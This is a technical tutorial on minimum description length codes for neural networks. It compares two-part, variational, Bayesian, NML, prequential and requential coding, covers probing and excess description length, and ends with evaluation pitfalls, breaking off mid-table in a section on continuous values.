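1. Alice draws a precise value w from Q, using a string of random bits to make the draw.
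2. She sends w to a very fine tolerance t with the code based on P. This takes −log₂ t − log₂ P(w) bits, which is a lot.
3. She sends the data, using the network with the weights she drew.
4. Bob decodes the data. He now has everything Alice trained on, so he runs the same learning algorithm and arrives at the same Q.
5. From Q and w, he works out which random bits Alice used for the draw. There are −log₂ t − log₂ Q(w) of them.

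The bits from the last step are a refund. Alice could have used part of some other compressed file in place of random bits, and Bob would now have that part without any further message. After the refund, t cancels, and the average net cost of a weight is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P. The whole codelength is

KL(Q‖P) + the average, over weights drawn from Q, of −log₂ P(data | weights).

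For example, let P have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, let Q have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and let t be 0.001. If the draw lands on 0.5, Alice sends 11.5 bits and Bob recovers 8.0. Averaged over all draws, the net length is 2.8 bits. If the network could work with a standard deviation of 0.5, the weight would need 0.64 bits, and a weight whose Q equals P needs none. A model with a million parameters can therefore have a short description if most of them have little effect on its predictions. Noisier weights also make the predictions noisier, so training has to find the best balance between the two terms.

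The weak point is the choice of Q, the distribution over the network's weights. Researchers usually give each weight its own independent Gaussian because this keeps the calculations manageable. Such a Q can't represent the fact that two weights may vary freely as long as their sum stays the same, so Alice uses extra bits to specify the weights more precisely than the network needs.

### The Bayesian mixture code

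Alice can also avoid choosing parameters altogether. She and Bob agree on a prior π(θ) and encode the data with the average of the model's probabilities over all parameter values:

P(data) = ∫ P(data | θ) π(θ) dθ.

With a flat prior, which treats every probability of a one as equally plausible, the 100 digits take 75.5 bits. That is slightly less than with the two-part code, which is redundant. Alice could have sent the same digits using any of the ten settings, so nine of the ten possible messages for that string go unused.

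The variational code is always longer than the Bayesian code unless Q is the exact posterior, the distribution over parameters that follows from the prior and the data by Bayes' rule, in which case the two are equal in length. The Bayesian code would be the natural choice for a neural network, but nobody can compute the integral it requires over every possible setting of a million weights. The Bayesian code is also longer when the prior gives little probability to the parameters that fit the data.

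### Normalised maximum likelihood

A flat prior suits some strings better than others. If all 100 digits had been zeros, the best fit would have cost nothing and the Bayesian code 6.7 bits, twice the excess it has on the original string. Normalised maximum likelihood (NML) removes this unevenness. Alice lists every dataset that could have occurred, finds the highest probability that the model can give to each, and divides by the sum:

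P(data) = max P(data | θ) / Σ max P(data′ | θ),

where each maximum is over θ and the sum runs over all possible datasets data′. The sum exceeds 1 because each dataset gets its own favourite parameters. For 100 binary digits it is 13.2, so every string costs log₂ 13.2, or 3.7, bits more than its best fit. As Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues (2020) recount in *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models*, Shtarkov showed in 1987 that this is the best code for the worst case.

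| Code for the 100 digits | Bits | Excess over best fit |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 100.0 | 27.8 |
| Two-part, ten settings | 76.5 | 4.3 |
| NML | 75.9 | 3.7 |
| Bayesian mixture, flat prior | 75.5 | 3.3 |

The sum becomes a problem when a model is flexible. Suppose a network can fit any labelling of the MNIST pictures perfectly. There are 10^60,000 labellings, each with a best-fit probability of 1, so the excess is log₂ 10^60,000, or about 199,000 bits. The NML code for such a network is no shorter than a code that uses no model. In regression the sum becomes an integral and can be infinite. A linear model with more parameters than observations can reproduce any outputs exactly, so its best-fit density is the same everywhere. Dwivedi and colleagues note that limiting the range of possible outputs makes the integral finite, but the resulting excess depends only on the size of that range.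 An alternative is to multiply the likelihood by a "luckiness" function that favours some parameters over others, but the excess then depends on the function chosen.

In the table, the three codes that use the model have excesses close to ½ log₂ 100, or 3.3 bits. For a model with d parameters and enough data, these codes and the prequential code all use about (d/2) log₂ n bits more than the best fit. The proofs assume that different parameter values give different predictions, that the model can express the true source of the data, and that the trained model uses all d dimensions. The first assumption fails for neural networks because swapping two hidden units changes the list of weights but not the predictions. Blier and Ollivier say that deep networks usually satisfy none of the three. The choice of code can then change the result by orders of magnitude, compared with about one bit in the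 example.

### Blier and Ollivier's measurements

In 2018, Blier and Ollivier measured this. Alice sends the labels of either MNIST or CIFAR-10, which contains 50,000 small colour photographs, also in ten classes. The table lists codelengths in thousands of bits and the corresponding network's accuracy on new pictures.

| Code | MNIST | Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
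| Two-part, 32-bit weights | > 8,600 | 98.4% | > 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed weights | > 400 | 98.4% | > 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, random subspace | > 9.28 | 90% | > 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 24.1 | 95.5% | 89.0 | 61.6% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The three two-part rows come from other researchers' networks. They are lower limits because they count only the weights, not the labels. Even after pruning, rounding and retraining, the compressed networks' weights alone took far more bits than the labels do without a model. The random-subspace method needs far fewer bits. Alice and Bob use a shared seed to generate a random low-dimensional slice through the space of all weights, and Alice trains only within that slice. She then sends only her position in it, which for MNIST is 290 numbers of 32 bits each. The resulting networks are much less accurate, because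 the method's inventors stopped at 90% of full performance.

The variational code does compress the labels. It also passed a useful check. Ordinary training can make a network memorise random labels perfectly, but when Blier and Ollivier gave a network random MNIST labels and trained it with the variational objective, the codelength settled at the no-model value and the weights contained no information. On the true labels, however, the networks with the shortest variational codes were small and rather inaccurate. Part of the inaccuracy comes from testing them with randomly drawn weights instead of average ones. (The paper isn't consistent about the MNIST result. One of its tables has 22.2 thousand bits and 98.2% accuracy.)

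The prequential code was about six times shorter than the variational one on MNIST and half as long on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it took 4,100 bits, or 0.07 bits per label. At the earlier rate of 7.94 bits per parameter, 4,100 bits would encode only 517 parameters and none of the labels. The network used for this result has eight convolutional layers, which contain over a million weights, assuming the usual 3 × 3 filters. On CIFAR-10, switching between networks as the data accumulated shortened the code further, to 34.6 thousand bits.

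Blier and Ollivier concluded that having many parameters doesn't prevent compression. Before their experiment, one could have taken the variational results to mean that the most accurate networks don't compress their data. They were surprised that the variational method, which is designed to minimise description length, did so badly at it, and they left the reason open. The search for Q may have stopped short of the best one, or independent Gaussians may approximate the posterior too poorly. The exact Bayesian code, which nobody can compute here, may also be longer than the prequential one. They doubted that the prior was the cause, since several priors gave similar results.

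### What a parameter costs in a linear model

Linear models are simple enough to show exactly where parameter counting goes wrong. Dwivedi and colleagues define a complexity measure, MDL-COMP, for linear regression with any number of features. They start from NML codes with a luckiness function that favours small coefficients, the same preference as in ridge regression, and they allow a different strength of preference along each independent direction in the data. MDL-COMP is the smallest number of bits per observation by which such a code exceeds the code based on the true distribution, plus the bits for stating the chosen strengths. It comes to

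(1/2n) Σ log(ρᵢ + σ²/wᵢ²),

where ρᵢ measures how much the inputs vary along direction i, wᵢ is the true coefficient along it, and σ² is the noise variance. Without the bits for the strengths, each direction contributes ½ log(1 + ρᵢwᵢ²/σ²).

In this second expression, ρᵢ is about n when the features are standardised and uncorrelated. If n is 100 and the coefficient is as large as the noise, the direction adds ½ log₂ 101, or 3.3 bits, to the description length, which is about the familiar ½ log₂ n. If the coefficient is a tenth as large, the direction adds half a bit, and at a hundredth it adds 0.007 bits, so a parameter that the data can't distinguish from zero adds almost nothing.

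The sum also has at most n terms, however many features there are, because n observations can vary in at most n directions. In simulations with 200 observations and random Gaussian features, MDL-COMP grew in proportion to the number of features d until d reached 200, then only as log d. Dwivedi and colleagues also prove that the excess codelength puts an upper limit on the model's average error at the training inputs, measured against the noiseless outputs.

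The formula contains the true coefficients, which are unknown in practice, so the researchers approximated it from the data to tune ridge regression. The approximation often did about as well as cross-validation, the usual method of tuning on held-out data, and needed less computation. They also follow the custom of leaving out the digits needed to state each strength precisely. With fewer features than observations, including those digits would add about ½ log₂ n bits per direction, the same amount that the measure otherwise avoids adding for weak directions.

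### Making small networks minimise their own description

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) returned to the two-part code in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* and used it as the training objective. They encode a network's units, connections and activation functions, and write each weight as a fraction. The weight 1/10 therefore takes fewer bits than 0.02234, which is 1,117/50,000, whereas weight decay would penalize 1/10 more because it is larger.

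They tested the objective on six artificial languages, such as strings of a's followed by equally many b's. For each language, they put a network that predicts the next symbol perfectly into a population of networks, then let an evolutionary search mutate the population and looked at what survived. On the a's and b's, the MDL search kept a 139-bit network whose codelength on test strings was 0.1% above the optimum. The search that used weight decay as the penalty moved to a 600-bit network whose codelength was 11.4% above it. The pattern held across the languages. Networks from the other searches fitted the training strings better than the true distribution does, but did worse on the test strings.

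Abudy and colleagues describe MDL as selecting perfect solutions over approximations, but their results include an exception. For strings of correctly nested round and square brackets, the perfect network takes 579 bits and the training data takes 2,122 bits under it, for a total of 2,701. The search found a 327-bit network under which the data takes 2,130 bits, for a total of 2,457, but that network is 2% worse than the optimum on test strings. MDL correctly favors the smaller network for that amount of data, since it saves 252 bits on the network and adds only about 9 to the data. At that rate, the perfect network would need about 29 times as much training data to have the shorter total.

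The larger obstacle is computation. The encoded length of a fraction jumps as the weight it represents changes, so gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, can't minimise that length. Each search ran on 250 processor cores for up to two days to find networks that fit into a few hundred or a few thousand bits.

### Requential coding

Prequential coding scales to large networks, but it wastes bits when the aim is to measure the model rather than the data. Suppose Bob's model has learned that 20% of the digits in a long string are ones. Each further digit still takes 0.72 bits on average, although there is nothing left to learn. Language-model training data contain a lot of this unpredictable detail. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, July 2026) avoids encoding it by never sending the real data.

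Their method uses two networks. The student is the model that Alice wants to send. The teacher, which only Alice has, normally trains on real data. Alice and Bob start with identical untrained students and the same random seed, and repeat four steps.

1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate training batches. Both copies produce the same series because they share the seed.
2. Alice compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for the candidates and accepts one. Her rule makes the accepted batch equivalent to a random sample from the teacher.
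3. She sends the number of that candidate.
4. Bob regenerates the batch from its number, and both students train on it.

At the end, Bob has the trained student without having received a weight, a real training example or the teacher. If Q is now the teacher's distribution over batches and P is the student's, the expected length of one message is at most

KL(Q‖P) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Q‖P)) + 5.21 bits.

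The first term dominates when batches are large. Suppose the student assigns equal probability to zeros and ones, while the teacher assigns ones a probability of 20%. Apart from the overhead, which is shared across the batch, a digit sampled from the teacher costs 0.28 bits, whereas sending a specific digit to this student would cost 1 bit. Once the student's probabilities match the teacher's, this cost falls to zero, while the prequential code still uses 0.72 bits per digit.

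Qiu and colleagues tested requential coding on networks with 100 million parameters, each trained on 2 billion tokens of text or image data. It used ten to a hundred times fewer bits per token than prequential coding. The prequential code for a whole network was longer than a plain file of its 32-bit weights, while the requential code took less than 4 bits per parameter. Quantisation, which stores each finished weight with fewer digits, can go down to about 4 bits per parameter before performance suffers noticeably.

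More surprisingly, Qiu and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer bits to reach the final loss of their smallest model, and the number fell as the parameter count grew a hundredfold. Combining up to eight networks of 77 million parameters also reduced it. Larger models learn more from each batch, so the teacher has to supply fewer bits of correction. Quantisation can't be used to show this, because it needs at least one bit per parameter. A billion-parameter network that has seen only a few examples would still take at least a billion bits, even though Bob could recreate it from a seed and those examples. However, part of the advantage of large models comes from the extra computation Bob does when he retrains them, and Qiu and colleagues think a better method might shorten the codes of small models too.

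For now, requential coding can be used to calculate a description length, but not practically to send a file. Finding a suitable candidate takes about 2^KL attempts, where KL is the divergence between teacher and student in bits. If they differ by 0.01 bits per token, a batch of 524,288 tokens has a divergence of about 5,200 bits, and no computer could search through 2^5,200 candidates. To calculate the length without this search, one can sample directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training.

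The score also measures only the student, so anyone who wants to measure an existing network must train a student to imitate it and accept that the two differ. The total only grows during training, so it still includes whatever the student learned early and later forgot.

### Choosing a code

| Question | Suitable code |
|---|---|
| Which of several small models suits plentiful data? | Two-part, at ½ log₂ n bits per parameter |
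| The same, with real prior knowledge of the parameters | Bayesian mixture |
| The same, with protection against the worst case | NML, if its sum is finite |
| What can a network minimise while it trains? | Variational, or weight decay as a rough version |
| How well do a network and its training method compress this dataset? | Prequential |
| How much information did a trained generative model absorb? | Requential |
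| How small a file can hold these particular weights? | Two-part, with quantised weights |

Prequential and requential codes are poor training objectives because, as *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes, neither naturally provides a low-compute signal for each batch that gradient descent could follow. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also estimates absorbed information from the regret, which takes less compute than the requential code and needs only the losses from an ordinary training run. The regret isn't the length of any code for the model, and in the paper's tests it was typically several times the requential length, but the two measures ranked datasets similarly. The paper recommends the regret for rough rankings, since the requential calculation typically took two to ten times as long.

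An evaluator should use the same code for every model in a comparison. On CIFAR-10, a network with a variational codelength of 89,000 bits isn't necessarily worse than one with a prequential codelength of 45,300 bits, because changing the code alone can produce a gap of that size. Alice may also try several codes on each model and keep whichever gives the shortest message, provided she tells Bob which one she used. With four codes to choose from, telling him adds two bits to the message.

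## Computing a prequential codelength for a neural network

In a prequential code, Bob learns the model from the data as they arrive. For the string of 80 zeros and 20 ones from the comparison of classical codes, Alice and Bob agree to predict each digit from the counts so far, plus one imaginary 0 and one imaginary 1. Before the first digit, a 1 has a probability of 1/2. After three 0s and a 1, it has a probability of 2/6. Alice encodes each digit with the current prediction, and both of them then update their counts. The string takes 75.5 bits, exactly as many as with the flat-prior Bayesian mixture, because the two methods give it the same probability. Without the imaginary digits, a 1 would have a probability of zero after an opening 0, and the first 1 would take infinitely many bits.

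A neural network gets its predictions from training rather than counting. Training is too slow to repeat after every item, and its result depends on the order of the data, whereas the counting code takes 75.5 bits in any order. Most of the practical choices deal with these two problems.

### The procedure

Before Alice sends any labels, she and Bob agree on the learner: the architecture, initial weights, optimiser, random seed, and rules for choosing settings and for stopping. They also agree on the order of the data and the block schedule. In *Rissanen Data Analysis*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) treat the learner as a program that Alice sends first. Evaluators usually leave the program's length out of the codelength, which is harmless if the learners they compare take similar amounts of code.

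For a classification task with k possible labels, the calculation is as follows.

```
bits = size(block[1]) * log2(k)            # uniform code
sent = block[1]
for b = 2 to B:
    fit, held = split(sent, 90%, 10%)
    model = train(fit, held, seed)         # tune and stop using held
    for (x, y) in block[b]:
        bits = bits - log2(model(y | x))   # score first
    sent = sent + block[b]                 # train on it only afterwards
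return bits
```

Bob can reproduce every step, since each network depends only on labels he has already decoded. A network trained on the full dataset adds nothing to the codelength, because Alice has no labels left to send by then. If the learner starts from a pretrained network, Bob must have that network too, and Alice can use its predictions to encode the first block. The codelength then leaves out what the network learned in pretraining.

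### Choosing the blocks

If Alice retrained after every label, the total work would grow with the square of the number of labels. For 950,000 labels, it would be about 475,000 times the work of one ordinary training run. Blocks of growing size avoid most of this work. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) uses eleven blocks, with the first ending at 0.1% of the data and each later endpoint roughly double the previous one. The training sets of the ten networks this requires add up to almost exactly the size of the full dataset. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, the whole calculation takes about as long as training once on everything.

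Perez and colleagues use nine blocks. The first ends at 64 examples, and each later endpoint is a constant multiple of the one before. For a dataset of 10,000 examples, that multiple is 1.88.

Larger blocks increase the codelength, because the network that encodes an item hasn't been trained on the earlier items in the same block. Suppose that after training on t items, a network's loss exceeds its eventual level by c/t. Encoding the next t items with that network adds an excess of t × c/t = c to the codelength, whereas updating after every item would add c ln 2, or about 0.69c. Doubling the total number of items with each block therefore produces 44% more excess than updating after every item, and increasing it tenfold produces nearly four times as much. If the excess loss falls more slowly, as 1/√t, doubling adds about 21%. Two learners should be compared using the same block schedule,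 because otherwise part of the difference between their codelengths may come from the blocks.

The uniform code for the first block usually matters less. In one of Voita and Titov's experiments, with 45 possible labels, the first 0.1% of the data took about 5,200 of the 96,000 total bits.

### Tuning on data already sent

Networks trained on a few dozen examples are often overconfident. If such a network gives the correct label a probability of one in a million, that label alone adds about 20 bits to the codelength. Alice can reduce the overconfidence with temperature calibration, which uses a single number to make all the network's probabilities more or less extreme. She chooses this number using labels that Bob already has but that the network didn't train on.

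Perez and colleagues set aside 10% of the labels already sent and use them to choose the training settings and the stopping point. In some experiments they also use them to set the temperature. Bob can repeat these steps, so they add nothing to the message.

Mixing the network's predictions with a uniform distribution limits the codelength of any single label. With ten possible labels and a 1% weight on the uniform distribution, every label has a probability of at least 0.001, so none takes more than 10 bits. Mixing adds at most 0.015 bits to any label's codelength.

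Perez and colleagues also describe a code that uses several kinds of model. Alice trains M kinds, encodes each block with whichever gives the shortest code, and uses log₂ M bits per block to tell Bob which one she used. With ten kinds of model and eight blocks after the first, this adds 27 bits. The result depends less on any one architecture, but Alice has to train ten times as many networks.

### Retraining, continuing or replaying

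At each block boundary, Alice can start again from random weights or continue training the network she already has. She can also skip the blocks and update one network after every small batch of new data, but a network that trains only on new batches tends to forget old ones. He and Lin (2020), in *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression*, measure this forgetting in bits, as the increase in an old item's codelength after later updates. They trained VAEs on the MNIST digits one class at a time. The VAEs forgot the most when trained only on the current class and almost nothing when trained on everything seen so far. The usual remedy is replay, mixing old items into later training.

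In *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) compared these approaches on four sets of labelled images: EMNIST (handwritten characters), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes). They ran each method 250 times with randomly drawn settings, or 100 times on ImageNet. They varied the network size and the number of passes through the data, so the amount of computation ranged over about two orders of magnitude. Updating after every batch with replay gave the shortest codes over most of that range, except on CIFAR-100 with the largest compute budgets, where retraining from scratch did better.

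A rough calculation suggests why replay makes good use of computation. With doubling blocks and 50 passes per network, retraining takes about as much work as 50 passes through the full dataset, and so does replaying 50 old batches for every new one. But the block method encodes the second half of the labels with a network trained only on the first half, while the replay network has trained on every batch before the one being encoded.

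The table lists their codelengths in thousands of bits, alongside earlier results from block-wise retraining. The earlier MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures are from Blier and Ollivier.

| Dataset | No model | Earlier result | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 199 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 166 | 45.3 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 332 | – | 126 |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50 network) | 12,800 | 4,790 | 3,190 |

Replay alone doesn't explain these improvements. When Bornschein and colleagues tested replay on CIFAR-10 without three of their additions, the code took 46,700 bits, slightly more than Blier and Ollivier's. Weight standardisation, which rescales the network's filters, saved 8,500 bits on its own. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty, saved less. So did forward calibration, which adjusts the temperature on each new batch after scoring it and before training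 on it. The comparison at equal computation is stronger evidence for replay, because the competing methods could use similar improvements.

With continued training, a network that trains first on part of a dataset and then on all of it often generalises worse than one trained on all of it from scratch. On CIFAR-100, the replay network with the shortest code in one sweep ended with a test error of 32.0%, against 28.1% for the same architecture trained in the ordinary way. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that this effect explains why retraining from scratch did better on CIFAR-100, and they know of no reliable fix for it.

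Replay also needs quick access to old data. Limiting the number of stored items made the codes much longer. Bornschein and colleagues therefore keep the data on disk and read it through several pointers that move forward through the sequence. After t items, a pointer jumps back to the start with probability 1/t, which makes every past item about equally likely to be replayed.

Equal replay worked best on shuffled data. On about 37 million photographs in chronological order, where the task was to predict where each was taken, favouring recent photographs gave clearly shorter codes than equal replay. Shuffling is reasonable when the order of the data carries no information. If a model will have to predict the future from the past, chronological order tests that ability, whereas shuffling would let the network train on later items before predicting earlier ones.

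Even with unlimited replay, a prequential code restricts each training step to the data Bob already has. In *Prechastic Coding*, Flood and Lió suggest that this restriction may not suit effective learning and replace it with a guided, noisy sequence of intermediate steps. Their method rivalled prequential coding in some of their experiments.

### Probing with description length

Researchers often use prequential codelengths to find out what a network's internal activations represent. They freeze a language model, feed it sentences, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as each word's part of speech from the activations. High accuracy is weak evidence that the activations encode parts of speech, because the probe may have learned the task by itself.

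Voita and Titov tested this with a control task that gives every word type a random tag, which stays the same in all contexts. The activations have no special structure for these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. The language model was ELMo, whose layer 0 represents words without their context. Codelengths are in thousands of bits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
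|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags have a much longer codelength because the probe needs far more examples to learn them. Voita and Titov repeated the layer 0 test with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter codelength in all ten. Codelength also ranked layers 1 and 2 in the same order across five seeds, whereas their order by accuracy changed with the seed.

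The variational code gave similar results, and at layer 1 it was 85,000 bits long, shorter than the prequential code. Blier and Ollivier had found the variational code far longer than the prequential code on images. Voita and Titov used a different variational method, which removes unneeded units from the probe, and they suspect the earlier method caused the poor result.

The ranking of representations by codelength can depend on the amount of data. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways of representing MNIST digits for a probe. With 60 images, features from a VAE trained on MNIST gave the shortest code, at 94 nats, against 123 for features from a network trained on CIFAR-10. With 31,936 images, the VAE features took 4,898 nats and the CIFAR-10 features 2,165. The VAE features are therefore better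 for learning from a few dozen labels, and the CIFAR-10 features are better for learning from thousands. For this reason, papers that report a codelength should always include the number of items.

Whitney and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. The evaluator chooses an acceptable loss, ε, and adds up only the loss above it:

surplus description length = Σ max(0, expected loss after i items − ε).

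Once the probe's loss falls to ε, further data add nothing to the total. With ε at 0.1 nats per image, the CIFAR-10 features took 261 nats and the raw pixels took 1,837. The VAE features had taken 1,705 nats when the data ran out and still had not reached a loss of ε. With 60 images, none of the three came close, so the method could give only lower bounds rather than a premature ranking.

### Dividing the total between model and noise

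A prequential codelength combines what the network learned with what remained unpredictable. Regret is a simple way to separate them. After the last block, the evaluator trains a final network on all the data, calculates the codelength of the same data under it, and subtracts this from the prequential total to get the regret. On a plot of loss against the number of items, regret is the area between the learning curve and the final loss. Voita and Titov interpret it as the description length of the model, since the final network's codelength is the number of bits Alice would need to send the data if Bob already had that network.

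Finzi and colleagues use the same area to estimate a quantity they call epiplexity. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a fixed amount of computation, they select the one that minimises the program's length plus the expected codelength of the data. The length of that program is the epiplexity, which measures the structure that an observer with limited computation can extract. The expected codelength measures the part of the data that looks random to such an observer.

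They illustrate the difference with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step under a simple rule. A language model had to predict the row after 48 steps from the starting row. Under rule 15, the loss fell almost at once, so the area was small. Under rule 30, the loss never fell, so the area was again close to zero. Under rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training, so the area and the estimated structure were large.

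Finzi and colleagues say this estimate is a heuristic. It relies on a theorem that the length of the shortest program for the model equals, up to small terms, the shortest length for the data and model together minus the shortest length for the data given the model. But the two measured codelengths are only upper limits on those shortest lengths, so their difference can be too high or too low. Suppose the shortest lengths are 1,000 and 900 bits, which leaves 100 for the model. If the measured codes take 1,050 and 1,020 bits, the estimate is 30. The theorem also doesn't limit running time, so the short program it implies for the model might run far longer than the computation budget allows.

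Memorisation causes another problem. Suppose Alice sends 60,000 random labels for the MNIST pictures. The labels are unpredictable, so sending them takes at least about 199,000 bits. If the final network has memorised them all, it needs almost no bits to encode the same labels, and the regret is about 199,000 bits. If we interpret the regret as the model's share, the model contains a large amount of information about these particular labels and none about how to label new pictures. Finzi and colleagues mostly avoid this by measuring the loss on each batch before training on it and measuring the final loss on held-out data.

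### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, build the held-out loss into the definition:

excess description length = prequential codelength − n × average test loss of the final network.

In the random-label example, a final network that gives every label on new pictures a probability of 1/10 has a test loss of 3.32 bits per label, so the excess is about zero. Bornschein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a prequential codelength of 31,900 bits and a test loss of 0.24 nats (0.35 bits) per label. Encoding 50,000 new labels at that rate would take 17,300 bits, so the excess is about 14,600 bits.

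The excess can't be negative on average if no training step increases the expected loss on new data. Overtraining breaks this condition. A network that memorises random labels is usually overconfident about new pictures, so its test loss rises above 3.32 bits and the excess becomes negative. A value near zero can mean either that the model already performed the task well or that it learned nothing, and an evaluator has to look at the test loss to tell which.

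Donoway and colleagues designed the measure for fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained language model on a particular task. They want to distinguish eliciting an ability the model already has from teaching it a new one. Task performance may not reveal which occurred, since in either case the model may fail before fine-tuning and succeed afterwards. The difference matters for safety because a hidden ability may take very little data to bring out.

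The experiments cover arithmetic and reasoning with Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and a smaller-scope model trained on simple stories. As the dataset grew, the excess per token fell steadily when fine-tuning elicited an ability, but rose at first when it taught a new one. With randomly permuted labels, the excess fell to nearly zero. Teaching some models a relevant skill beforehand, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol, made the later task look like elicitation and cut the information it needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. That experiment is the best evidence that the measure responds to prior ability and not just to differences between tasks.

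The results also bear on how many parameters fine-tuning needs to change. Methods such as LoRA save memory by training only a small set of added parameters. Donoway and colleagues report that these methods fall behind full fine-tuning above about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of excess per trained parameter for elicited abilities, and above 1 bit or more for taught ones. With a million trained parameters, the thresholds would be 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicited abilities and at least a million bits for taught ones. Nobody has yet derived these thresholds from theory.

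*Bits That Count* (2026) extends the tests to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. It finds that reaching comparable performance takes orders of magnitude less information through elicitation than through teaching, and that a single example is sometimes enough to achieve much of a model's best performance. Donoway and colleagues explain that one example can show the model which of its existing skills the task requires. Even a yes-or-no label can convey many bits. If only one of 1,024 equally plausible rules predicts "yes", a learner that averages over the rules gives "yes" a probability of 1/1,024. That answer takes 10 bits to send and eliminates the other 1,023 rules.

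The measure doesn't show how a model improved. Some of the early gain may come from learning the expected answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer. The excess also depends on the training method. A higher learning rate may lengthen the early part of the code while lowering the final loss, so comparisons between tasks or models should use the same method.

### Errors and how to detect them

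The most damaging programming error is to score a batch after training on it. The receiver can't train on a batch first, because he needs the predictions to decode its labels. Many networks memorise a batch in a few steps, so the error can make a learner look excellent. Replacing the labels with uniformly random ones exposes the error, because no valid code can be expected to shorten them. If the program still reports a large saving, the labels are leaking into the predictions. Labels also leak if the evaluator adds up training losses from the second or later passes through the data.

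Choosing settings on the full dataset also leaks information, but the amount is easy to bound. If Alice computes a valid prequential codelength for each of 250 settings and keeps the shortest, she can tell Bob her choice in 8 bits. That is negligible for CIFAR-10 but not for Whitney and colleagues' 60 images, where the shortest code took 135 bits. This calculation works only if Alice and Bob listed the settings beforehand. A researcher who keeps adjusting a model after looking at the results has no such list, and the model's advantage may shrink on new data. Unequal tuning is a separate problem, because a learner with 250 attempts will usually beat an equally good one with five.

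Bornschein and colleagues consider duplicates a reason to prefer prequential codes to test sets. If a collection has three copies of every photograph, most pictures in a random test set also appear in the training data, and a network that only memorises will score almost perfectly. A prequential code counts all the bits needed to encode the label the first time a picture appears. But later copies can still distort a comparison. With ten labels, a pure memoriser needs 3.32 bits for the label of the first copy and almost nothing for the other two, an average of 1.11 bits. It therefore compresses this collection better than a model that needs 1.2 bits for every picture, including new ones. Yet the memoriser can only guess the labels of new photographs. If a large group of items has almost no loss, it may contain duplicates, and the evaluator should recompute the codelengths after removing them.

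If training is unstable on small amounts of data, the early blocks show it. A block that takes more bits per label than the uniform code usually means that the network is overconfident. Large differences between seeds in the early blocks also suggest unstable training. Both signs are easier to see when the bits are reported for each block rather than as a single total.

### Comparing two learners

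The codelength varies with the order of the data, the initial weights and other random choices, so one run per learner isn't enough. Perez and colleagues report the mean and standard error over five seeds. They tune the settings only on the first seed and reuse them for the rest, which saves computation but means the standard error doesn't include variation due to tuning.

Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same data order for every learner or averaging over several orders. Doing both allows a paired comparison. In the invented example below, two learners have five runs each, and corresponding runs use the same order and seed. Codelengths are in thousands of bits.

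| Run | Learner A | Learner B | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1 | 50.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 52.3 | 53.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 49.0 | 49.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 51.4 | 52.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 54.2 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 51.2 | 52.0 | 0.8 |

Each learner's mean has a standard error of about 0.75. If we treated the two sets of runs as unrelated, the difference of 0.8 would have a standard error of 1.07 and would look like chance. But an order that is hard for A is also hard for B, and subtracting within each run removes that shared variation. The mean of the five differences has a standard error of 0.07, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 1.0.

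This interval covers new orders and seeds for the same data. It doesn't show whether A would win on another sample from the same source. To test that, the evaluator can draw several smaller datasets without replacement and repeat the comparison on each. Whitney and colleagues resample with replacement, which is safe for them because they measure the loss on separate validation data. In a prequential code, the model could be scored on copies of items it had already trained on.

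Plotting the cumulative difference in codelength also helps, because it shows where in the data the difference arises. Bornschein and colleagues made 100,000 colour images by placing a different MNIST digit in each of the red, green and blue channels, with the red digit as the label. Networks that saw only the red channel and networks that saw all three did about equally well on held-out images. Over the whole sequence, the red-only network's code was about 300 nats, or 430 bits, shorter. Most of that gap arose in the first 2,000 images, while the three-channel networks were still learning to ignore green and blue, and it barely changed afterwards. The 430 bits therefore measure how quickly the networks learned, not how well they predicted at the end.

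## Prequential codelengths for continuous values

A classifier gives a probability for every label, so Alice can encode the next label as soon as the classifier has made its prediction. A regression network's prediction isn't enough by itself, because Alice and Bob also need a variance before the next value arrives. With a Gaussian, the codelength of the sequence is

codelength = Σ [½ log₂(2πsₜ²) + eₜ² / (2sₜ² ln 2) − log₂ d],

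where eₜ = yₜ − ŷₜ is the error on value t and sₜ² is the variance for that value. Both ŷₜ and sₜ² may depend on the current input and on everything Alice has already sent, but not on yₜ.

### Setting the variance in advance

| Source of the variance | Formula for sₜ² |
|---|---|
| A constant agreed in advance | s₀² |
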